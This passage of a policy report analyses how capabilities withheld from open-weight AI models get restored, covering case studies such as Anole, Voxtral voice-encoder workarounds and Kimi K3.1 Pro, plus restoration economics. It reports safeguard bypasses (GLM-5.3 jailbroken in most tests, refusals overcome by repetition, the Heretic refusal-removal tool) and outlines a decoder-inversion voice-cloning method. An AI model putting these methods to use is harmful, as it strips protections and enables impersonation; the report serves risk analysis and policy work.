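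The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from models that usually refuse to write attacks, it could have collected many answers about programming but few about the hardest stages of an attack. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot trained the model less on attacks.

Newer estimates vary with the model and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, which has a separate index of general ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. For each open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted back from the day the weights became public to the release of the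 first public closed model that scored at least as high.

| Source | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
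| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. These figures count from public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A rival can end the value of withholding a model, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders because it could build complete attacks on its own. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The authors work for Anthropic, but GLM-5.3 also achieved the best result the security company Irregular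 had recorded for an open model. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### How a rival limits the protection

A developer can't count on the whole gap as protection, because part of it has usually passed by the time the core comes out. If a closed model first shows a skill at time T, open models follow after a gap g, and the developer publishes its core at time P, then

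useful life of the withholding ≤ T + g − P

Suppose a closed model acquires a hacking skill in January and open models acquire it in July. A developer that publishes a core model without the skill in April gains at most three months of protection, and could gain less if the withheld module leaks or someone rebuilds the skill at low cost. A developer that publishes in August gains none, since anyone can already download a model with the skill elsewhere.

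For virology, g could be much longer or shorter than for hacking. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Developers want their models to be good at programming, which brings some hacking ability, but they have less commercial reason to teach detailed virology. If every developer withheld it, no open rival with that knowledge would appear, and the limit would not apply.

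However, a single exception would undo this. A rival's open model could also serve as a teacher for the core. The core's owner could ask it millions of questions on a private machine, where no company counts the questions or bans the account, so distillation would be easier than from any hosted model.

A developer can try to keep rival models from supplying a withheld capability by sharing its methods with competitors and agreeing with them on what to leave out. It can also keep testing rival models and publish its own module once withholding it no longer protects anyone, so that legitimate users can use it.

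A developer can also give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.AI gave defenders much less time with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights after two weeks of testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users before attackers exploit the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded. The attack worked on six recent versions of Firefox. Delivering fixes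 sooner after publishing them would give attackers less time to do this, whichever model they use.

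## Models already released with a part left out

Developers have released several models without a part that users wanted, most often the part that generates images or copies voices. None of these models used GRAM, and a voice encoder is much less dangerous than a virology module. But the releases show that people sometimes rebuild a missing part and sometimes use a different model instead.

### Image output in Chameleon

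In June 2024 Meta released Chameleon to researchers in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Meta had trained the model to read and produce text and pictures in any order. As a safety measure, the public version accepted both but produced only text, according to the newsletter *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy*.

Chameleon is trained to predict the next token, whether it stands for part of a word or part of a picture. A separate program converts each picture into 1,024 tokens, each from a fixed list of 8,192. Training on pictures therefore shaped nearly all of Chameleon's weights. Only a small part of the output head, the last layer, is used solely to produce image tokens.

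The following month, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, described how they had restored image output in the smaller version by training just that part of the head. Each of the 8,192 image tokens has 4,096 weights there, which gives

4,096 × 8,192 ≈ 33.6 million

weights, or about 0.5% of the model. They left nearly everything else unchanged. The training used 5,859 pictures and took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed for a newer model, that comes to $16.

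The restored model, Anole, could generate images of a steaming cup of coffee beside a croissant or dinosaurs walking through Times Square, and could write an illustrated recipe for cooking eggs. Chern and colleagues judged it only by looking at examples like these. They had no access to Meta's full version, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of the lost performance came back. Anole was good enough for several of the same researchers to use it as the starting point for a later project, described in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025).

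Chern and colleagues wanted an open model that could mix text and pictures without a separate image generator, which no other open model they compared could do. Meta's precaution delayed public image output by about a month, and the version people then got, Anole, came with a warning from its developers that they had not trained its image output to be safe.

Chameleon is a poor guide to how long a deleted virology module would stay missing, because its image capability was mostly suppressed rather than deleted. The knowledge was still in the weights, and Chern and colleagues only had to reconnect it to the output.

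### Filtered pictures in Stable Diffusion 2

When Stability AI released the open image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, it removed the earlier versions' ability to draw nudity. The company ran a classifier over the training pictures to estimate how likely each was to be unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and discarded those that scored above 0.1. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, explained that if an open model could draw both children and sexual content, people could combine them.

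Many users were angry. Some complained that the model had also become worse at imitating living artists, probably because its new text encoder, the part that interprets the user's request, was trained on different data. When the model lost a skill, users couldn't easily tell whether the developer had removed it on purpose.

The filter also discarded many harmless pictures of people, so the model drew people badly. Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further after raising the threshold to 0.98. The new threshold still excluded the most explicit pictures. The version for smaller pictures took another 220,000 training steps, about 16% of the original's 1.4 million. That is far more than the fraction of a per cent in the protein experiments, but Stability AI was trying to improve the whole model and had no reason to look for the least training that would restore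 one skill.

Some users retrained the new series. Waifu Diffusion 1.4, a model for anime pictures, is based on it. The group Unstable Diffusion raised about $56,000 on Kickstarter for models with fewer restrictions before Kickstarter stopped the campaign in December 2022.

Most hobbyists stayed with version 1.5, which had come out in October 2022, a month before the filtered model. It could already draw what they wanted, and they had begun to build a large collection of fine-tuned models and adapters for it. Those adapters didn't work with version 2, so switching would have meant giving them up.

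The filtering may well have made Stable Diffusion 2 harder to misuse, but it did little to reduce the number of people who could generate such pictures. Few people needed a restored version, so the scarcity of restored versions doesn't show that restoration was difficult. A developer that released a model with virology and then published a core without it would be in the same position, unless the new core was so much better at everything else that people wanted to add virology to it.

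### Speech models without the voice encoder

Several developers have published speech models that can read any text aloud but can't copy a voice the user chooses. In the full version, an encoder converts a short recording into numbers that describe the speaker, and the speech model uses those numbers to speak in that voice. The developers leave out the encoder and supply the numbers for a set of approved voices.

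In July 2025, the French laboratory Kyutai released its speech model Kyutai TTS without the encoder that lets it copy a voice from a 10-second recording. To prevent abuse, Kyutai (2025) instead provided hundreds of ready-made voices and invited people to donate their own. It had considered watermarking, which hides a signal in the audio to mark it as artificial. But Kyutai explains that users can easily turn off a watermark in an open model, and that in its early tests every watermark used by existing speech models disappeared when the audio passed through Mimi, Kyutai's audio compressor.

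*Unmute Encoder*, published by a user called jspaulsen, provides a substitute for the missing encoder. Kyutai had released recordings of its approved voices along with the numbers its encoder produced from them, and jspaulsen used these pairs as training examples. The substitute passes a recording through Mimi, which is public, and then through a small network trained to turn Mimi's output into the encoder's numbers, 64,000 of them for 10 seconds of audio. The published version had trained for only 500 steps, or about 83 passes through the examples.

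This is distillation from very little data, and it is unclear how well it worked. jspaulsen reports an error score but no listening tests. A network trained on the same few voices dozens of times may reproduce those voices well but do badly on new ones. Kyutai could have made the attempt harder by publishing fewer pairs of recordings and numbers, though users would then have had fewer voices.

ByteDance left the encoder out of its speech model MegaTTS 3, citing security, and set up a queue where people could submit recordings for academic use. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc argued that outsiders could help find weaknesses in the encoder if ByteDance published it, and that leaving it out made the model less useful for research.

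Another user, ACoderPassBy, then released an unofficial encoder that let people copy voices with MegaTTS 3. A public demonstration, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, describes the result as far from the best available but good enough for some purposes. Somebody also packaged the model with an encoder as *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, which accepts recordings of three to 24 seconds and has a one-click installer for Windows. One person's work made the missing feature available to people who could not have built an encoder themselves.

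### Working backwards from the decoder

Mistral AI withheld the encoder when it released Voxtral TTS, a speech model with four billion parameters, in March 2026. With the encoder, the model can copy a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. According to Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the public version has 20 preset voices, and the company directs anyone who wants a different voice to its hosted service. Trying to copy a voice with the public weights produces an error message saying that the encoder is missing, according to the guide *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* from vLLM, which makes a popular program for running models.

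Mistral did publish the decoder, because the model can't produce sound without it. The decoder does the encoder's job in reverse, converting codes into audio. Towards Data Science's *A guide to voice cloning on Voxtral with a missing encoder* describes how to use it to find the codes for a new voice:

1. Start with a guess at the codes for the recording.
2. Run the guess through the decoder and compare the resulting sound with the recording.
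3. Calculate how to change the codes so that the two would sound more alike.
4. Make the change and repeat.

This is similar to training, except that the program adjusts the codes and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each code must come from a fixed list, so it can't move by a tiny amount. The program therefore calculates the change as if the codes could take any value, then rounds them to the nearest permitted ones.

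Finding the codes for eight seconds of audio took about an hour on an Apple computer. Voxtral divides speech into 12.5 frames a second, so the program had to find codes for 100 frames. A real encoder would do this almost instantly. The delay matters little to someone who wants to imitate one particular person, because they need to find the codes only once. It would be a much bigger obstacle to a service that copied thousands of voices.

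The copies are only approximate. In Mistral's own tests, listeners preferred the complete Voxtral system to a commercial rival in 68.4% of comparisons of copied voices, but nobody seems to have tested the workaround in the same way. No full replacement for Voxtral's encoder appears to be in wide use, although people downloaded the model about 87,000 times in one month.

One likely reason is that other open models could already copy voices. In January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen laboratory released Qwen3-TTS, which can copy a voice from three seconds of audio, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time. Its licence allows almost any use. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* describes another model from the same month, Pocket TTS, which can copy any voice and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. So by March, leaving the encoder out of Voxtral could protect hardly anyone from having their voice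 copied.

Pocket TTS also came from a developer, Kyutai, that had withheld voice copying six months earlier. This time Kyutai asked people to pass an access check before downloading the voice-copying weights. But its licence let them redistribute the weights, so OpenEnsemble did not have to break or rebuild anything to make *pocket-tts*, an open copy intended to let users skip the check. A developer that shares a virology module with vetted laboratories would need a licence that forbids redistribution, and even that would only give it grounds to sue if a laboratory passed the module on.

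### Security data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is the release most relevant to dangerous capabilities. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although the company had not set out to produce a hacking model.

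*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, during which the model practises and a program rewards success. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

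It then compared this model with one trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choice. It had three attempts at each task. The scores for the two older or rival models come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

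| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Moonshot's comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish a score for the version they decided not to release. But removing the data withheld very little. As a share of the improvement over Kimi K3, the loss was

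(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

The released model kept the other 83%, a gain of nearly 48 points, without the security data that Moonshot identified. Moonshot may have missed some security data, but the more likely explanation is that training on programming also makes a model better at hacking. Deleting a module that held only security texts would probably also leave this part of the ability in the core.

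A user may not even need to retrain the model to make up the difference. Suppose every task is equally hard and each attempt has the same chance of success, p. The released model's score then gives

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81, so p ≈ 0.43

With five attempts instead of three, the released model would solve 1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so extra attempts would probably recover less of the lost performance than this. They would still recover some, and would require only more computing.

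The scores are also weak evidence about harder targets. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks by running code of its own choice, but it never did so in the browser test that UK AISI and CAISI gave it in July. Moonshot's test must be considerably easier, perhaps because of the hints. The removals could have made a bigger difference, or none, on difficult flaws, where general programming skill may not be enough.

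### Moonshot's more limited aim

Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It was not trying to make the model harmless. Maier adds that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example when they check old software that few people review.

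By this standard, a loss of 9.5 points could be enough. The unfiltered version would have scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, while the released version scored lower. If Moonshot's figures are right, the release gave attackers little they couldn't already get from another open model.

The standard is weak, though, because it depends on what everyone else has published. If each developer stays just behind the leader, hacking ability in open models can keep rising as fast as in closed ones, with a delay of a few months. Maier also points out that the comparison with closed models relies on an internal test that outsiders can't check. Moonshot may have had legal reasons as well. AsiaOne reported that the week before, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that search for vulnerabilities.

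Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, no outside group appears to have repeated the exploit test on them or tried to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. One obstacle is the model's size. If it needs as much memory per parameter as Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning all of its weights would take more than 22 terabytes of memory, although training a small adapter would take far less. Attackers also have little to gain, because recovering 9.5 points would not make the model much better, and they can already download a slightly better one from DeepSeek.

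The experiment would be more worthwhile for a researcher, because Moonshot has published the score that full recovery would have to reach. Attackers have plenty of public material on software flaws to train on, so a test with that material would show whether removing security data from the late stages of training slows them down. Kimi K3.1 Pro inherits everything Kimi K3 learned in pretraining, including anything about security, so some of the missing skill is probably suppressed and could return quickly.

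### Why some parts came back

The cases differ mainly in how much of the capability was still in the published files and in whether people had something else to use:

| Model | Left out | Still in the release | Main alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Image output | Nearly all it had learned about pictures | None that worked the same way | Restored within about a month |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Pictures rated unsafe | General drawing skill | Version 1.5 | Most users kept the old version |
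| MegaTTS 3 | Voice encoder | Ability to use any encoded voice | Other voice-copying models | Unofficial encoder |
| Kyutai TTS | Voice encoder | The same, with worked examples | Pocket TTS, six months later | Small substitute of unknown quality |
| Voxtral TTS | Voice encoder | The same, with the decoder | Qwen3-TTS and Pocket TTS | Slow, approximate workaround |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security data from late training | Most of its hacking ability | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | No known attempt |

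In Chameleon and the speech models, the developer removed a way of reaching a skill but left the skill in place. MegaTTS 3 could already speak in a stranger's voice once somebody supplied the right numbers to represent it. The missing part was therefore small, and people could infer what it had to do from the rest of the model, which it had to fit. A published GRAM core reveals much less about its missing virology module. It has learned to work without the module, so it doesn't depend on a missing part with a specific function.

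People could also check immediately whether a restored part worked by looking at a picture or listening to a voice, and they had plenty of harmless pictures and recordings to train on. Neither is true of virology, so the quick recovery of Chameleon's image output probably makes a virology module look easier to rebuild than it would be. Evo 2, whose developers left out viral genomes, is a closer comparison. Researchers restored an unknown share of its missing capability.

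People did not always rebuild a missing module when demand for it was high. Many Stable Diffusion 2 users were annoyed by the omission, but they could use version 1.5 instead. Chameleon had a much smaller audience with no equivalent model, and a handful of researchers restored its missing module within weeks. A developer who sees that nobody has rebuilt a module should therefore check what people are using instead before concluding that the protection works.

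Nobody seems to have restored the part missing from MiniMax-Music3, an open music model. The model comes with a decoder that turns its codes into sound, but it lacks the matching encoder, which would let people feed in their own recordings. In the discussion *RVQ encoder*, a user called arifqai asked whether the developer would release it. A commenter said the encoder was in one of the published files, then corrected this because the file held a different encoder. MiniMax has not said that it left the part out for safety, and few people may want it. The method that worked on Voxtral might also work here, since it needs only a decoder and somebody willing to spend the time.

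## Who has reason to restore a withheld capability, and at what price

Whether people restore a missing capability depends on what it is worth to them, what the work costs and what they could use instead. One successful restoration may be enough to supply everyone else, as happened with the missing MegaTTS 3 encoder.

### How one copy can serve everyone

In 2002, four Microsoft engineers set out why copy protection could not keep popular works from spreading. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copied music, films and programs, from discs handed to friends to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

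1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

Only one person has to defeat the protection, because everyone else can then download the unprotected copy without any expertise. Biddle and colleagues add that protection then makes the paid version less attractive than the free one, so a seller may earn more by dropping the protection and competing on price and convenience.

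The argument depends on how easily people can get copies. If everyone interested could get one at once, even sophisticated protection would achieve nothing. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, somebody in each group would have to break the protection, so even weak protection would be highly effective. Before the mid-1990s, friends passed each other tapes and floppy disks, and a copy could take weeks to arrive. Biddle and colleagues expected small groups to return if courts shut down the large networks, with a few very active members carrying files between groups.

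The darknet argument covers only works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and excludes military and industrial secrets. A virology module that only the developer and a few laboratories hold is much closer to an industrial secret, so the argument applies only once somebody publishes a stolen or rebuilt version.

A copied model can be harder to use than a copied film. Nearly everyone who wanted a free film already had something to play it on. Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and the user would then have to rent or buy data-centre equipment to run it. A restored model that fits on a laptop would spread much more easily. About 41% of the altered models that 10a Labs counted had between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits home computers.

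### Products sold with features disabled

Sellers themselves create some of the demand for missing features. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was 50% slower than its existing one. PC Magazine found the two were identical except for extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). Deneckere and McAfee explained in *Damaged Goods* (1996) that manufacturers do this to charge customers different prices, and that it can leave everybody better off.

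Suppose a law firm would pay $1,000 for the fast printer or $500 for the slow one, and a student would pay $400 or $350. Ignoring production costs, a seller that offers only the fast printer earns the most by charging $1,000, which is more than the student will pay. If the seller also offers the slow printer for $350, it has to cut the fast one to $850 so that the firm doesn't switch. The seller now earns $1,200 instead of $1,000, the firm saves $150, and the student has a printer.

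*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) shows that this strategy is profitable only if the reduced version loses a larger share of its value for customers who would pay a lot than for customers who would pay little. In this example, the slow printer is worth 50% as much as the fast one to the firm and 87.5% as much to the student.

The same condition gives the best customers a reason to undo the damage. The law firm would save money by buying the slow printer and having the extra chips removed, if removal cost less than $500. The student would pay at most $50 to have them removed. In McAfee's example, a Sharp DVD player's remote control had a plastic cover over the button for playing European discs, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover.

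Unlike a manufacturer that slows down a printer so it can charge more for the fast version, a developer that withholds a virology module is trying to prevent misuse, and its core model has no hidden switch that restores the capability. But a law firm can always pay $850 for the fast printer, while a researcher who fails the developer's vetting can't buy the module at any price, so rebuilding it may be the researcher's only way to get it.

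### A model of the decision

Someone has a financial reason to restore a capability if

V > R + P

V is how much more the restored capability is worth to that person than the best alternative they already have. R is the recovery cost, including data, labour and failed attempts. P is the expected penalty, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. For example, a 2% chance of losing $500,000 gives a P of $10,000.

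If the restorer publishes the result, a later user needs only

v > k + p

where v is the value to that user, k is the cost of copying and running the model, and p is the user's own expected penalty. R has disappeared, because the first restorer has already paid it.

A capability can stay missing even when many people want it. Suppose restoring it costs $300,000 and 1,000 people would each pay $500 for it. Together they would pay $500,000, but none would pay $300,000 alone. Restoring it requires either someone willing to cover the full cost or someone who can collect the money from many people.

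Subscriptions are one way to make money from a restored capability. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied "uncensored" models, which lack safeguards against harmful answers, and the services that use them. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If a quarter of them paid, it would take in about $70,000 a month, or $420,000 in six months, before expenses.

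### The price for a $100 million model

For the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues restored, recovery took 0.25% to 0.42% of the computing used in pretraining. Applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, this gives

$100 million × 0.0025 = $250,000

$100 million × 0.0042 = $420,000

These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate, and they come from the most expensive test. Maiwald and colleagues also measured recovery separately for different groups of viral proteins, using the 650-million-parameter model. The table converts several of their results into the same terms:

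| What the restored model had to match | Model size | Share of pretraining | Cost for a $100 million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions for viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses | 3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $250,000–$420,000 |
| Average score on the effects of mutations | 3 billion | 0.08–0.13% | $85,000–$125,000 |
| Predictions for pathogens of concern | 650 million | 0.10–0.14% | $100,000–$140,000 |
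| Predictions for influenza A | 650 million | At most 0.05% | At most $50,000 |

The model's capabilities on the proteins most relevant to misuse were among the cheapest to restore. Someone who wanted only those would have no reason to pay to restore its capabilities on obscure viruses that infect bacteria.

Other errors could mean the true price is higher. A developer with its own machines may pay less per calculation than a restorer who rents them. The figures also leave out the cost of data, wages and failed attempts.

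The largest uncertainty is whether a percentage measured on small protein models applies to a huge language model. The restorer could also choose a smaller core, or stop once the model is useful for one job. A $250,000 recovery cost might then protect the largest model from full recovery, but the restorer could still get the capability for less.

### What cheap removal did to supply

Removing a model's refusals doesn't require restoring any missing knowledge, so R is close to zero. It took some understanding of how a model works internally until late 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

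Heretic accounts for only part of that growth, as it was used to make 54% of the new models in the first quarter of 2026. But making the work easier also brought in more people and kept more of them going. The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055, and Heretic's users were less likely than users of other methods to stop after one model.

Biddle and colleagues noted that a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network. Model copying is similarly concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face. The busiest had a public page for requesting models, with about 3,000 discussions. One of the other two has since disappeared from the site, but the copies on other accounts and sites do not depend on it.

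Easy access seems to matter more to application makers than the number of models on offer. The number of new applications using altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic, around when Ollama, a program for downloading and running models with one command, became a mature way to distribute altered models. A restored virology model would probably reach far fewer people if nobody packaged it for ordinary users.

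This market shows how people share altered models, but it offers little evidence of whether they would pay to rebuild missing knowledge. Heretic can process many different models, whereas each core without virology would need its own training run. The training data could be reused, so if one group published a good collection of virology texts, people restoring another core could skip the most difficult part of the work. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face alongside the models.

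### Hobbyists and companies

Hobbyists often value the challenge, the recognition or the principle that people should control their own software. These motives are enough for a job that costs $80 or takes an evening, but not for one that costs $250,000. Even Unstable Diffusion's crowdfunding campaign for less restricted image models raised only about $56,000. Hobbyists are therefore likely to restore small models and wait for somebody else to restore large ones.

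Hobbyists are the people most likely to share a restored capability, because they have to share it to get recognition. Many already have an outlet for their lawful interests, as console owners did when makers allowed homebrew software. For example, a hobbyist who wants to practise hacking can use an open model that already has the skill.

Companies have more money, and some have a strong lawful reason to restore a withheld capability. In biology, a vaccine maker would be among the best placed to do it because it employs people who can choose the texts and check the results. If a private virology model would save the company $2 million and hosted access would save it $1.2 million, V is the difference, $800,000, which is well above the illustrative cost. The company would have little reason to publish the model, though an employee might leak it.

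Biddle and colleagues observed that corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. A licence that forbids restoration would therefore raise P considerably for the vaccine maker but hardly at all for an anonymous hobbyist.

Some companies sell unrestricted models. Venice.ai, for example, charged $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, according to 10a Labs. At that price, it would have to sell 1.25 trillion input tokens to take in $250,000, before subtracting the cost of running the model. A company like this could recover its costs only by restoring a popular capability. Dangerous virology has far fewer lawful customers than uninhibited conversation, and would bring much more legal trouble.

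### Criminals and states

Criminals who want to hack already have cheap alternatives to restoring a withheld capability. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were combining programs that let AI agents carry out much of an attack with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. The agency said the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of these attacks.

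The programs came from legitimate security work, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, so criminals didn't need to build their own. Lawfare described a hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The developers controlled both models but evidently didn't stop him in time.

The prices of available models also discourage people from restoring a withheld capability. At advertised rates, a long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. V4-Pro was clearly weaker on that test but matched Opus 4.5 on shorter hacking tasks. It occasionally refused those tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

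A criminal group might spend $250,000 on a hacking module that could do something no available model could. If attacks that depended on the module earned the group $5 million, they would easily repay the investment. The group would probably keep the module secret or charge for access, because publishing it would help competitors and prompt defenders to fix the flaws it exploited.

Criminals share methods with each other when they lose little by doing so. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced users gave newcomers scripts and detailed instructions for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT, a commercial service for criminals. A method for restoring a hacking module could spread the same way.

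A state can easily afford $420,000, and its expected penalty is usually close to zero. Even a state that could train its own virology model might restore a published core to save a few months or to keep its questions off a foreign company's servers. States also use tools because they are convenient. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent attack program in the British report.

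### The demand for dangerous biology

Millions of people wanted free films and could watch them without obviously harming anyone. Far fewer people want to make a dangerous virus, and those who do have good reason not to seek collaborators, since a stranger who offers to help might be a police officer. They would probably resemble the isolated groups in which Biddle and colleagues thought even weak protection could work.

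The market for altered models is consistent with this. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications in the 10a Labs study, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. Sexual role-play and storytelling were also among the main categories, but biology was not. Lin and colleagues found that people on the underground forums mainly wanted uncensored models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

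This is fairly weak evidence of low demand, because a person planning a biological attack would have no reason to publish an application for it and could ask a general chatbot. Download counts don't help much either. Lin and colleagues counted over 19 million downloads of Mistral 7B, but it is an ordinary model, released without moderation, and many people who downloaded it presumably wanted a good small model.

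It is also less reassuring for biology than for films that few people can restore the capability, because a single group with a working restored model might be able to cause many deaths without sharing it. The darknet argument is therefore about how quickly access spreads, and doesn't account for the harm that the first group to restore the model can do alone.

Biologists with lawful, harmless motives may be more likely to publish a copy of the restored capability than people who intend harm. The biologists are more numerous, have better data and are used to publishing their work.

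### Vetted access and AI agents

Vetted access can remove much of that lawful demand. For the vaccine maker, V is only the extra $800,000 that a private model would save compared with hosted access. If the developer improved confidentiality enough for hosted access to save $1.9 million, V would fall to $100,000, less than the $250,000 cost of restoration.

AI agents lower R by reducing the skill and labour it includes. An agent can write and debug a training program and monitor a run that lasts for days. How much this saves depends on the size of the core. Replacing an engineer whose time costs $10,000 saves nearly the whole expense if the computing costs $80, but only about 4% if it costs $250,000.

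The number of people who might succeed changes too. Suppose n people are interested in restoring a capability, and each independently has a probability q of doing so within a year. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 10,000 people each have a one-in-10,000 chance of restoring a withheld capability. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If vetted access satisfies nine-tenths of them, that chance falls to about 10%. If AI agents then make each remaining person ten times as likely to succeed, it returns to 63%. These numbers are invented, and real restorers copy each other's methods, but the example shows that easier tools could readily cancel out even a very successful access programme.

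For virology, vetted access probably has the larger effect for now, because it gives the people best able to rebuild the module, virologists, a reason not to. An agent can do the programming for a novice, but someone still has to judge which texts are sound and whether the restored model's advice would work in a laboratory. An agent that runs on the core is poorly suited to making these judgments because it also lacks the virology knowledge.

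Hacking is easier for an agent to relearn, because it can test an attack on a copy of the target software and try again if it fails. Vetted access would still satisfy many security professionals, but more people without that access could restore the skill without expert help. Whether they did would depend mainly on how much better the restored model was than the open models they could already download.

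## What the evidence implies for rules on open weights

A developer can't take back published weights, so it has to decide what to withhold before anyone knows how long the protection will last. Each of the main positions on open weights depends on a different assumption about how long that will be.

### Four positions on release

One position is that a developer may publish a model unless it adds to the danger from models already available. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that attackers could not fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, and that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Thinking Machines reasoned similarly before publishing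 its Inkling models, and Moonshot followed a version of the same rule when it wanted to stay behind the leaders with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This rule spares legitimate users from restrictions that don't protect anyone. It assumes that withholding a module is useful only until a rival releases a model with the same capability, which may take only a few months.

If a rule judges each new open model only against existing ones, many small increases in danger can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skills, and each new release may score up to three points more than the last. After ten releases the best open model could score 70, although no single release added more than three points. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, and recommend also considering a model's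 absolute level of danger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call the comparison with existing models "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

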